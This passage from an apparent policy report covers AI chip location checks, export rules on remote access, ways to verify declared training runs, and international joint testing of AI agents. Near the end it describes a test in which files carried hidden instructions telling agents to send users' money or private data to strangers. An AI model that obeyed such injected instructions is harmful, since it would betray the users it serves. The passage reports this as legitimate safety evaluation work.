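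Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space. The message has to travel there and back, so:

maximum distance in km = 200 × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply after 5 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 500 km of the landmark, provided that the signal travelled by fibre.

Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. Shenzhen, in southern China, is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. A reply from the island of Hainan, about 2,000 km away, would take at least 20. A chip that answers in 5 milliseconds can't be in either place. But it could be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km from Singapore, so one landmark can rule out China without showing whether the chip is in Singapore or Malaysia.

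Signal delay locates a chip precisely enough for most export controls, but the margin for error is smaller near a forbidden country. Qingdao in China is about 600 km from Seoul, so a chip in Seoul would have to answer a landmark in the same city within 6 milliseconds. A chip in Gdansk, about 100 km from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, would have 1 millisecond. Every millisecond the equipment takes to sign and forward the reply adds another 100 km to the estimate.

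IAPS worked through an example with real internet timings between data centres, though not with AI chips. A message between its landmark in Osaka and a machine in Tokyo took 4.665 milliseconds each way. That puts the machine at most 933 km from Osaka, which makes a location in China implausible. For a machine in Shanghai, the message took 24.24 milliseconds each way, giving a maximum distance of 4,848 km. Both Japan and a large part of China are within that distance of Osaka, so a regulator would have to investigate.

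Timing messages between landmarks a known distance apart shows how long messages usually take in each region, which can narrow these circles. The technical note cites research that located machines in Europe to within 100 km using 80 landmarks. But these tighter estimates depend on the network's usual delays, which can change, whereas the maximum distance depends only on how fast a signal can travel.

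### Why a slow reply proves nothing

The speed of light sets a minimum time for a reply, but the reply can arrive any amount later if the message takes an indirect route, waits behind other traffic, or is deliberately delayed by the owner. In an example from IAPS, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than the 349 or so between Seoul and Bratislava, although Bratislava is roughly nine times as far away.

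A quick reply therefore proves that a chip is near the landmark, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away. This suits export enforcement fairly well, because a smuggler in Shenzhen can easily make a chip seem farther from Singapore than it is, but needs to make it seem closer. Regulators can pass chips that reply quickly and look further into those that reply slowly. The technical note suggests comparing measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious readings persist.

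The number of lawful chips flagged depends partly on the signal speed the regulator assumes. Radio and laser signals can travel at close to 300 km per millisecond, which is faster than signals in fibre, so a chip using them could be farther away than a calculation based on fibre speed implies. Assuming the higher speed closes this loophole, but a 5-millisecond round trip then shows only that the chip is within 750 km. After some experiments with real timings, IAPS estimated that this stricter test might fail to clear lawful chips in more than half of cases.

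In the earlier example, a million chips were spread over 220 sites. If half the sites failed the test, BIS would have to check 110 in some other way, and many of those visits would find nothing wrong. If one in ten failed, it would have to check 22. BIS could handle 22 checks, and it could probably get closer to that number by placing more landmarks near the large data centres.

Location checks can also be cheated. Someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, attackers might take over a landmark, and an unusually fast connection might make a chip seem closer than it is. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by a "fingerprint" of its hardware, which would make a stolen key useless. Their prototype re-identified up to 100 per cent of the chips in small-scale tests. This is encouraging, but the tests were far smaller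 than a system covering millions of chips.

IAPS expects the method to deter companies that fear getting caught. A government without that fear could probably defeat it, but would have to keep spending money and effort to do so. The publicly known smuggling cases mostly involve brokers and front companies, so a check that works only against companies that fear getting caught would still be useful.

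### Chips that do not answer

A chip in a crate has no power or network connection. It can't answer a landmark until somebody installs it, so the method can't detect a diversion in transit. US authorities have tried to cover this gap with physical trackers. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) relays a Reuters report that they hid trackers in shipments they considered at high risk of diversion. A tracker can follow a box at least until someone opens it and finds the device, which makes it more useful for investigating a suspicious buyer than for monitoring every shipment.

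Owners can also keep an installed chip off the internet. Some do so for ordinary security reasons, and a smuggler could do it to hide the chip. In either case, delay measurements cannot show where the chip is.

Regulators therefore need a rule for chips that don't respond. It could set how soon after delivery a chip must first respond and how often it must do so afterwards, and require owners to explain gaps caused by events such as repairs or resale. BIS would also need a registry of chips, since it can't notice that a chip is missing if it doesn't know the chip exists. If the allegations in the Super Micro case are true, the rule and registry together could have let BIS see that many chips sold to one buyer were not responding or were slow to respond, however convincing the replicas looked.

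### What it would cost

IAPS estimates that a basic system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Existing AI chips contain security processors that could probably do the signing after a firmware update (firmware is the software built into the chip), so the hardware would not need a redesign. A few dozen landmarks might be enough, at $1,500 to $3,000 each to set up and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Setting up 40 landmarks and running them for three years would cost $300,000 to $900,000.

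Avellar and Grunewald give a much higher estimate for the landmark network, $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus under $1 million for firmware development. At IAPS's highest running cost per server, $2.5 million a year would pay for almost 400 servers, so their estimate may assume a much denser network. Even $12.5 million a year would be only $12.50 per chip each year if spread over a million chips.

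*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is more cautious. It describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and warns that the method has serious shortcomings that have received too little attention. It still concludes that signal timing, with physical inspections to follow up leads, is the best option. CSET rates timing as more robust than video inspections or asking owners to mail chips in, whereas Avellar and Grunewald rate timing and mail-in requests equally highly.

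The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that, under a location-checking law, BIS would need the equivalent of 10 more full-time employees to write regulations, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. This would cost a total of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. The office did not estimate what the location checks would cost companies that already need an export licence, because a new licence condition doesn't count as a mandate under federal budget rules. The estimate therefore gives little indication of what chip designers and data centres would pay.

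The technology seems close to ready. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on Nvidia's H100, and they list the method among those that could start within about a year. More importantly, there is no evidence yet from a large, varied fleet of chips, so BIS can't know how often the system would flag a lawful data centre with a poor connection.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

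In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with the company's servers. The software was to be an optional update for customers who wanted to monitor the condition and inventory of their chips.

The product became Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a small program, called an agent, on their servers to collect data such as location, power use, temperature and memory traffic. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, points out that the software can't disable a chip, and that it is unlikely to stop smuggling because operators can decline to install it.

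Nvidia made the software generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but only the two newer generations support the cryptographic check that a component is genuine. The H100 is a Hopper chip, so many of the chips already abroad would get a weaker check.

In November 2026 Nvidia began to make the software compulsory for some customers. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to its chips. On 30 November, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate testimony, Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the software. Neoclouds are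 companies whose main business is renting out AI computing power.

TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is equivalent to 660,000 H100s, though many of the covered GPUs are probably newer and faster than H100s. Nvidia has not disclosed a timetable or any penalties. It could threaten to stop supplying a neocloud that refuses to comply, but this would do little to deter a front company that already has all the chips it wants.

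Customers see the location data on a dashboard. It isn't entirely clear who else sees it. TecnoAndroid says the agent sends its data to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, and Jacobs writes that Nvidia can tell when a chip turns up in a forbidden region. But Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive the location of every customer's chips. BIS apparently has no live feed. Nvidia presents the software as a way to establish the identity and location of chips during a BIS audit.

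This arrangement gives Nvidia a lot of control over evidence that could embarrass it. A company that sells chips to a neocloud has a commercial reason to accept an innocent explanation for a slow reply. To avoid conflicts of interest, CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmarks and the servers that collect the reports. It also wants a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. Both suggestions would improve on Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia could adapt to send its measurements to that third party.

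### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require location checks. Members introduced the bipartisan Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it unanimously in March 2026. The journalist Maggie Eastland reports that on 3 December the Senate Banking Committee's chairman, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to put the act in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the act will probably become law. As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the bill's final text and neither chamber had voted on it.

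In the summer, Huizenga (2026) offered a detailed version of the chip measures for the House's defence bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. Eastland's sources say that the measures changed very little in the final negotiations, so this version is a reasonable guide to the final ones, though details may differ.

Under that version, the Secretary of Commerce would have a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The permitted mechanisms include:

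- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another body the Secretary considers reliable;
- location verification by timed messages to a trusted landmark.

The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies. A large American cloud company might only have to vouch for its chips in Ireland, while a start-up in Malaysia might have to make its chips respond to a landmark every day. This flexibility makes sense because the risk of smuggling varies widely. But it also means that the act could take effect without anyone using signal delay to check a chip's location.

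If Congress enacts this version in December 2026, the department would have to report to Congress on possible mechanisms by July 2027 and propose rules by September. The requirement itself would be due by December 2027. The Secretary would be allowed, but not required, to keep a record of each exported chip's location and end user, which would amount to a registry.

The duty to report problems is weaker in the June version than in the text the House committee passed in March. The March text said the final rule "includes" a duty to tell BIS whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted. The June version says the rule "may include" one. Under both, companies would get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism first. Without the duty, a company could notice that a thousand chips had stopped responding and not tell BIS. If the final text leaves the choice to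 the Commerce Department, the department should impose the duty, because location checks have little value for enforcement if BIS doesn't learn the results.

Under the June text, nothing in the act directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's capability, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The same clause covers location checks that need physical changes to hardware, and mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. The act would not apply to chips in the United States.

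A clause in the Chip Security Act keeps the act from being read as an instruction to require a kill switch, but it doesn't stop a manufacturer from adding one. The clause also preserves the Secretary's powers under other laws. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, an advocacy group's defence of the bill, overstates the protection when it says the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches.

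Finally, the Secretary could waive the requirements after finding, among other things, that they unduly burdened American competitiveness. Congress would get 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification, so a waiver would at least be public enough to contest.

### The backdoor objection

In the summer of 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over its H20 chip. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the regulator's claim that American experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips "have location tracking and can remotely shut down the technology". Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors or kill switches.

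Timing a reply requires neither. The chip only has to sign a random number, and the landmark can estimate roughly how far away the chip is without access to the customer's models or data. But the suspicion that location checks could lead to remote control has some basis, because some supporters of the checks have discussed it. IAPS describes "region locking", which would disable or limit a chip whose location nobody could verify, and the technical note suggests that chips might slow down or switch off after failed checks. These proposals are not evidence that the H20 could do any of this, but they help explain why a foreign buyer might want more than a promise.

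According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Nvidia treated backdoors and tracking as one problem because either could damage overseas customers' trust and therefore reduce sales. The risk is real, particularly if buyers can switch to chips from a country that doesn't track them. Nvidia has made the Fleet Intelligence agent open source, which helps, but customers who can read the agent's code still have to trust the firmware underneath it.

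Security specialists quoted by TRT World think designers can build location checks without compromising the chip or its customers' confidentiality. Others worry that the checks would add points of attack. Hoefer argues in *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that tracking would create new vulnerabilities and impose major costs on trusted American firms while doing little to stop determined adversaries.

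The security risk depends mostly on how much the software does. A program that only relays signed numbers gives an attacker little to exploit. Fleet Intelligence collects far more, and some of its data, such as how heavily a customer uses its chips, would interest a competitor or a spy. A law should therefore require only the signed reply and leave the other measurements to customers who want them. The operator would also need to guard the results, because a list of where the world's most advanced chips are would itself be worth stealing.

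In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, also objected that the act's requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review's reporting. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, but about two weeks later it announced its own requirement for neoclouds. The claim that the idea is infeasible now seems hard to defend. "Untested" is fairer, at least for a system that has to withstand owners who are trying to deceive it.

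Hoefer would rather see better customer vetting, closer oversight of resellers and more monitoring of cloud computing. All three are useful, but the Super Micro allegations suggest that vetting is weakest against people who can supply convincing documents. A timed reply gives BIS evidence that doesn't depend on those documents.

Other critics think the act requires too little. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who admits to having no legal experience, objects that the March text called for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be random or at short notice. She also notes that Congress doubled the main deadline, from 180 days in the original bill to a year. The June text keeps both the word "periodic" and the one-year deadline. The Commerce Department could fix both problems without another vote, since the deadline is a maximum and nothing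 in the June text prevents surprise visits.

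## Checking what computing power is used for

Someone who could not legally have bought a chip can still use it while it stays in the building named on its export licence. Telepolis' *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* relays a Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, got access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. The deal was reportedly worth $100 million, and the Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding its Chinese customer. An inspector would presumably have found every chip where it was supposed to be. Laws on AI developers face a similar problem, because from outside a data centre, an undeclared training run looks much like any other heavy use.

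### Checks on cloud customers

The cloud company that rents out the chips is the obvious place to start. It can run the same know-your-customer check as a chip exporter, but repeat it every month, while an exporter usually checks once. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) points out that cloud companies already meter usage for billing and can reduce or cut off a customer's access at any time. But the paper also cites reports that customers linked to China have hidden behind intermediaries in countries with lax rules.

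A cloud company can then ask what the customer wants the computing power for. Avellar and Grunewald propose that large customers declare their line of business, planned workloads and locations. An accredited auditor who knows the country would compare the declaration with business registers and financial statements. A small biology laboratory renting thousands of chips would stand out. Avellar and Grunewald rate this check's effectiveness as low, because a well-funded evader can set up or buy a company whose business would explain the demand, such as an AI start-up.

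They give a medium rating to capacity audits, which measure how much computing power each customer received. The cloud company collects its allocation logs, which show who had which chips and when, and calculates each customer's total using the hardware method explained earlier. Suppose a customer rents 2,000 H100s for 90 days and each averages 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of its peak:

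2,000 × 90 × 86,400 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Chip-hours are firmer evidence than an estimate of total computation if the company has to assume the utilisation rate. An auditor who finds a bill for 2,000 chips but logs for only 1,500 should ask who used the other 500.

However, each cloud company sees only its own customers, so a customer who rents 500 chips from each of four companies looks small to all of them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share warning signs, as banks do to detect fraud. They also caution that some of the most worrying uses, such as weapons development, may not need unusually large amounts of computing power. A capacity audit would probably miss those uses.

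### The November 2026 rule

BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the user only results. It gradually moved away from that position. In May 2025 it warned that training models for Chinese companies could be a sign of a prohibited military or weapons use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Its new rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, goes much further.

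Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule covers data centres that provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) to or for companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

TPP multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. For an H100 that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's figure of about 750. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 760 H100s would perform a little under 10²⁵ FLOP in a year. INF Tech's reported rental was at least three times the threshold.

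| Situation | Who needs a licence, and when |
|---|---|
| A supplier knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that serves, or will serve, restricted companies above the threshold | The supplier, before shipping |
| The data centre can't or won't show how it checks its customers | The supplier, because BIS presumes that it knows of a prohibited use |
| A foreign data centre with chips already installed starts serving restricted companies above the threshold | The owner or operator, before the change |
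| A foreign data centre was already providing "significant" computing power to restricted companies when the rule took effect | The operator, within 90 days, or by 17 February 2027 |
| Restricted companies use the chips only for commercial recommender systems, such as an online shop's suggestions | Nobody, but BIS must receive a report |

The rule has no exception for data centres that American companies run abroad, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Linked data centres count together, so an operator can't escape the rule by splitting a customer's work between two connected sites. But a Chinese company that rented 700 chips from each of three unconnected providers would apparently stay below the threshold at all three. Law firms' summaries also leave unclear whether a data centre must count all its restricted customers together or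 each one separately. BIS should settle this, and is taking comments until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

The presumption about uncooperative data centres usefully strengthens suppliers' existing duty to investigate warning signs, but suppliers may struggle to find out enough. The rule also covers a data centre whose customer is, for example, a Singaporean firm training a model for a Chinese company, so Nvidia would need to know about its customer's customer's customer. The suppliers and data centres that carry out these checks also profit from the rental. BIS could make independent capacity audits a condition of the licences it grants.

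Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the rule also ended the validated end-user programme for data centres. The regular inventory reports that the programme required were a useful source of records.

Nvidia has indicated that it won't sell to customers who rent more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to a CNBC report cited in ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. Nvidia's policy would let an operator with 50,000 H100s rent 25,000 of them to Chinese companies, about 33 times the rule's threshold.

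### The Remote Access Security Act

The November rule may not survive a legal challenge. WilmerHale observes that BIS had supported a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently believing it needed one, and then issued the rule before the bill became law. BIS also, unusually, announced that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council.

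That bill, the Remote Access Security Act, passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026. It would let BIS license remote access to controlled items and punish violations, as it does for exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). Under Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026), a foreign entity would need a licence to use a controlled item through a cloud network. But the controls would apply only after a determination that the use "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. BIS would still have to decide which chips, users and amounts of computing power need a licence. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires the Secretary of Commerce to keep Congress informed of any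 rules planned under the act.

The bill could also cover chips inside the United States, which Tang and Tran describe as one of its aims. The November rule appears to leave these chips out because they are not exported.

The Senate has not passed the bill as a standalone measure. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that another measure, the AI Overwatch Act, contains provisions on remote access and that congressional leaders have approved it for the same defence bill as the Chip Security Act. Those provisions may differ from the ones in the House bill. Nvidia warned in July that the remote-access proposal could have "a material impact on our business", according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

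A good argument against strict limits on renting chips is that rented chips are easier to monitor than owned ones. Tang and Tran warn that Chinese companies that lose cloud access may turn to smuggled chips, which no cloud company can meter or switch off. But usage records help only if someone checks them and acts on them, and until November nobody had a clear duty to do so. It seems reasonable to require licences for large rentals and to grant some of them on condition that the operator reports usage, since refusing every application would give up that information.

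### Reporting a large training run

A US executive order from October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, or above 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and to disclose their cybersecurity and risk management. It also required reporting on computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second, about the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. The government revoked the order in January 2025.

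In the EU, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of using 10²⁵ FLOP to train a model, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing budgets before training, so many notices should arrive before the model is finished.

Both systems rely on the developer's own figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that neither the EU nor the United States set up an independent technical way to verify them. An outsider would have to look for other records of the run. Take the earlier example of 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, again at an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip:

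1.2 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 3 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds ≈ 3.5 million chip-days

On 50,000 chips, that takes about 69 days. A run of this size would leave evidence in several places:

- The cloud company's bills would show about 83 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, the customer would owe around $167 million.
- Allocation logs would show one customer holding 50,000 closely connected chips for ten weeks. Chips that answer users' questions tend to get busier and quieter over the day, while a training run keeps going all night.
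- At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, the electricity meter would show about 65 megawatts before cooling, or 1.6 million kilowatt-hours a day. Ansari cites a figure of 3,600 for BLOOM, an open model from 2022.
- Storage records would show the developer saving huge checkpoints at regular intervals.

A developer that owns its chips has no cloud bills to check, so electricity meter readings, purchase records and any chip registry matter more. Governments can collect some of this information directly. The Vanguard USA reports that Malaysia's trade minister has said data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use.

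None of these records proves that the chips were training a model. A climate simulation can also use a lot of power for weeks, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise false alarms. Software can classify workloads by combining data on power, network traffic and chip activity. In one set of tests, it identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. Even with that accuracy, it would produce many false alarms if training runs were rare. Suppose a cloud company hosts 1,000 large jobs, 20 of them training runs, and the software classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly. It will find 19 of the 20 training runs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs. Researchers have also not systematically tested such software against customers who disguise their work. These signals are therefore weak grounds for penalising a customer, though they are good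 reasons to ask questions.

### Recomputing parts of a declared run

Once a developer has declared a run, an inspector may want to know whether the declaration is true. The developer could have used forbidden data, for example, or trained for longer than it said. Yonadav Shavit (2023), in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to check without repeating the whole run:

1. During training, firmware on the chips occasionally records a digital fingerprint of the model weights in memory.
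2. The developer saves full snapshots of the model at intervals, along with the data, code and settings used between them.
3. An inspector reads the fingerprints from a random sample of chips. Each one has to match a declared run, and a fingerprint that matches nothing suggests an undeclared one.
4. The inspector picks some intervals at random, starts from the saved snapshot, repeats the training on trusted chips and compares the result with the next snapshot.

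Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the developer falsified 100 of them. A random sample of 20 intervals would include at least one false interval with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 per cent. If the developer falsified only ten, the probability drops to 18 per cent. Recomputing the 20 intervals means repeating 2 per cent of the run, which is 69,000 chip-days in the example above. Shorter intervals would reduce the computation needed for each check but require storing more snapshots. The weights alone in a snapshot of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits each.

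The comparison in the last step is difficult because different chips round numbers slightly differently, and these differences grow over many training steps. If inspectors tolerate the differences, a dishonest developer can hide some cheating within them, but if they don't, they will accuse honest developers. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, got identical results on three types of Nvidia chip by calculating at higher precision and sharing a record of how borderline numbers had been rounded. Their largest model had 117 million parameters, so a trillion-parameter model would be more than 8,000 times as large.

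*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduces a check that needs less computation. A model briefly performs better on data it has just trained on, so an inspector can test whether a snapshot of the model shows this effect for the data the developer claims to have used. Both methods require access to the weights and data, which developers guard closely. The inspector would have to work in a data centre that both sides trust, or inside a secure enclave like the one in Google's pilot.

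Recomputation is most useful for confirming what a declared run was. To find undeclared runs, the inspector has to rely on the fingerprints. That requires both firmware that the chips' owners can't tamper with and a reliable list of who has the chips.

### Counting operations on the chip

A bill shows how long a customer had a chip, but not how much of its capacity the customer used. Counters on the chip could measure this, and Ansari notes that H100s already count operations, memory use and traffic between chips. With a signed reading from each chip, a capacity auditor would not have to guess the utilisation rate.

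The existing counters are meant to help engineers find faults, and someone who controls the firmware could probably alter them. Ansari therefore considers them suitable for cooperative companies but weak against determined cheats. A safer design would use a separate processor in a tamper-proof case to monitor everything entering and leaving the AI chip. Some versions could also stop the chip at an agreed limit. Nobody has built a working prototype of such a meter. According to one estimate, development would take 18 months to four years, and it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use.

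Even a perfect count of operations would only give a total for training and other uses combined. Running a finished model for customers also takes enormous numbers of operations, so an auditor would still need logs or snapshots to work out how much of the total was training.

### Training spread over many sites

Most of these checks assume that a large training run happens in a large data centre. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, examines whether a developer could avoid notice by spreading a run over many small sites connected by the ordinary internet. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites combine their changes, which requires far less communication than normal training. The developer in the study keeps every site below the equivalent of 16 H100s, the strictest registration threshold proposed, and has up to two years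 to finish the run.

Rahman built a simulator that estimates how much useful training such a network could do:

useful compute = operations performed × efficiency of distribution × adjustment for model size

Efficiency falls mainly because copies trained on different data diverge, and combining them wastes some of the work. The size adjustment is needed because small sites have little memory, so they have to train a smaller model for longer than would be ideal.

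| Threshold crossed | Cost of hardware | Centralised compute that would give an equally good model |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (a proposed treaty) | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP (EU) | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (US states) | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The last row is less alarming than it looks. At Rahman's prices, 50,000 H100s in one data centre would cost about $2.5 billion and could finish the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in 69 days. The hidden network would cost 50% more, might take two years, and would produce a model only as good as one trained in a single data centre with about a sixth of the compute. No sensible company would do this to avoid California's law, which has a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation. A company that wants to sell its model openly also has little reason to hide the training. The lower thresholds are more worrying, particularly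 under a treaty that banned large runs, because a great many organisations could afford $1.6 million.

The highest figures are also uncertain. The largest real run of this kind used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about 1/200 of the amount in the last row, and Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. The simulator also assumes the developer has enough fresh training data and all the sites finish their work on time. But it also makes some pessimistic assumptions about the technology, which Google and others are still improving.

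Rahman doubts that monitoring internet traffic or capping connection speeds would stop such a network. Tracking chips looks more promising, because an inefficient network needs more of them than a normal data centre. Rahman also recommends counting memory as well as speed when deciding which clusters to register. The other recommendations are inspections and rewards for whistleblowers, since it would be hard for the staff of thousands of sites to keep a secret for two years.

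### Privacy and ageing thresholds

A customer can also split a run among rented clusters. Specialists consulted by Tang and Tran thought the monitoring threshold might have to be ten times lower if someone could divide a sensitive job among ten clusters. Cloud companies would then have to compare payment details, login times and patterns of use across many accounts. Most of the customers they monitored would be academics, start-ups and ordinary businesses.

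Cloud companies can limit this intrusion. They could count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning at a set fraction of the threshold, without access to the customer's data or code. Only customers who triggered a warning would have to explain their use, and the company could delete other customers' records after a fixed period. Some of the same specialists expected well-chosen thresholds to affect few people, because ordinary research uses a tiny fraction of a frontier run's computing power.

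The threshold is hard to set well because what it covers changes every year. Ansari cites an estimate that the compute used for frontier models doubles about every six months, so a fixed threshold covers more and more developers. Meanwhile, better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability. Rahman uses an estimate that the compute needed for pretraining falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 4 × 10²⁵ in a year, below the states' threshold, and about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, below the EU's.

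Given these trends, a regulator who wants to cover only the leading developers should keep raising the compute threshold, while one worried about a particular dangerous ability should lower it. Ansari cites a recommendation that the EU raise its threshold to 10²⁶. Since a single threshold can't serve both aims, lawmakers could keep a low one for simple notices, which cost developers little, and decide who needs a full audit using both a model's compute and tests of what it can do.

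## Sharing oversight between several parties or states

Most of the checks described so far depend on a single organisation at some step. Nvidia runs the software that locates its own chips, OpenAI decided which of METR's quotations the public could read, and the US government can rewrite its export rules without other countries' agreement. A rival government has little reason to trust any of these organisations. Shared oversight divides the work so that no company or government alone can see everything, change the rules or certify the result. Governments have started with joint tests of AI models, and researchers have proposed more ambitious versions for treaties between rival states and for chips that enforce agreed rules.

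### Joint tests by national institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science connects government testing bodies from nine countries and the EU, including UK AISI and CAISI. China is not a member. A joint exercise in February 2025 tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The network's next exercise, published that July, tested AI agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes it as the largest so far.

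Singapore led the first half, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It ran the main tests, and other members translated the tasks and graded the results in their own languages. The dataset held about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, including French and Telugu. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or private data to a stranger.

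Agents passed about 40 per cent of the English tasks. In their best languages, the two models passed about 57 and 35 per cent. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also counted refusing a harmless task as a failure, so not every failure involved harm.

The members also tried using two AI models as judges. The models disagreed with human graders in about 23 and 28 per cent of cases, and in most languages they were more lenient. The human graders could see the models' verdicts, which may have influenced them, so the real disagreement could be larger. An institute that graded a developer's agents only with another AI model would probably miss some unsafe behavior.

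The second half tested cyberattack skills. The UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office each ran the same two sets of hacking tasks on the same two models, then varied the settings one at a time. One model did worse when its answers were more random, while the other barely changed. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, led to almost no extra successes. The agents also hit software bugs in the test environment on 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so their scores may be too low.

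These details matter for shared oversight because two honest institutes could get different results for the same model, and the developer could then quote the better one. The network's main product in 2026 was guidance that addresses this problem. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed this guidance, its first for outside evaluators, in July. The guidance covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, bring out a model's full abilities and keep logs. The network seems to have published no new joint test that year.

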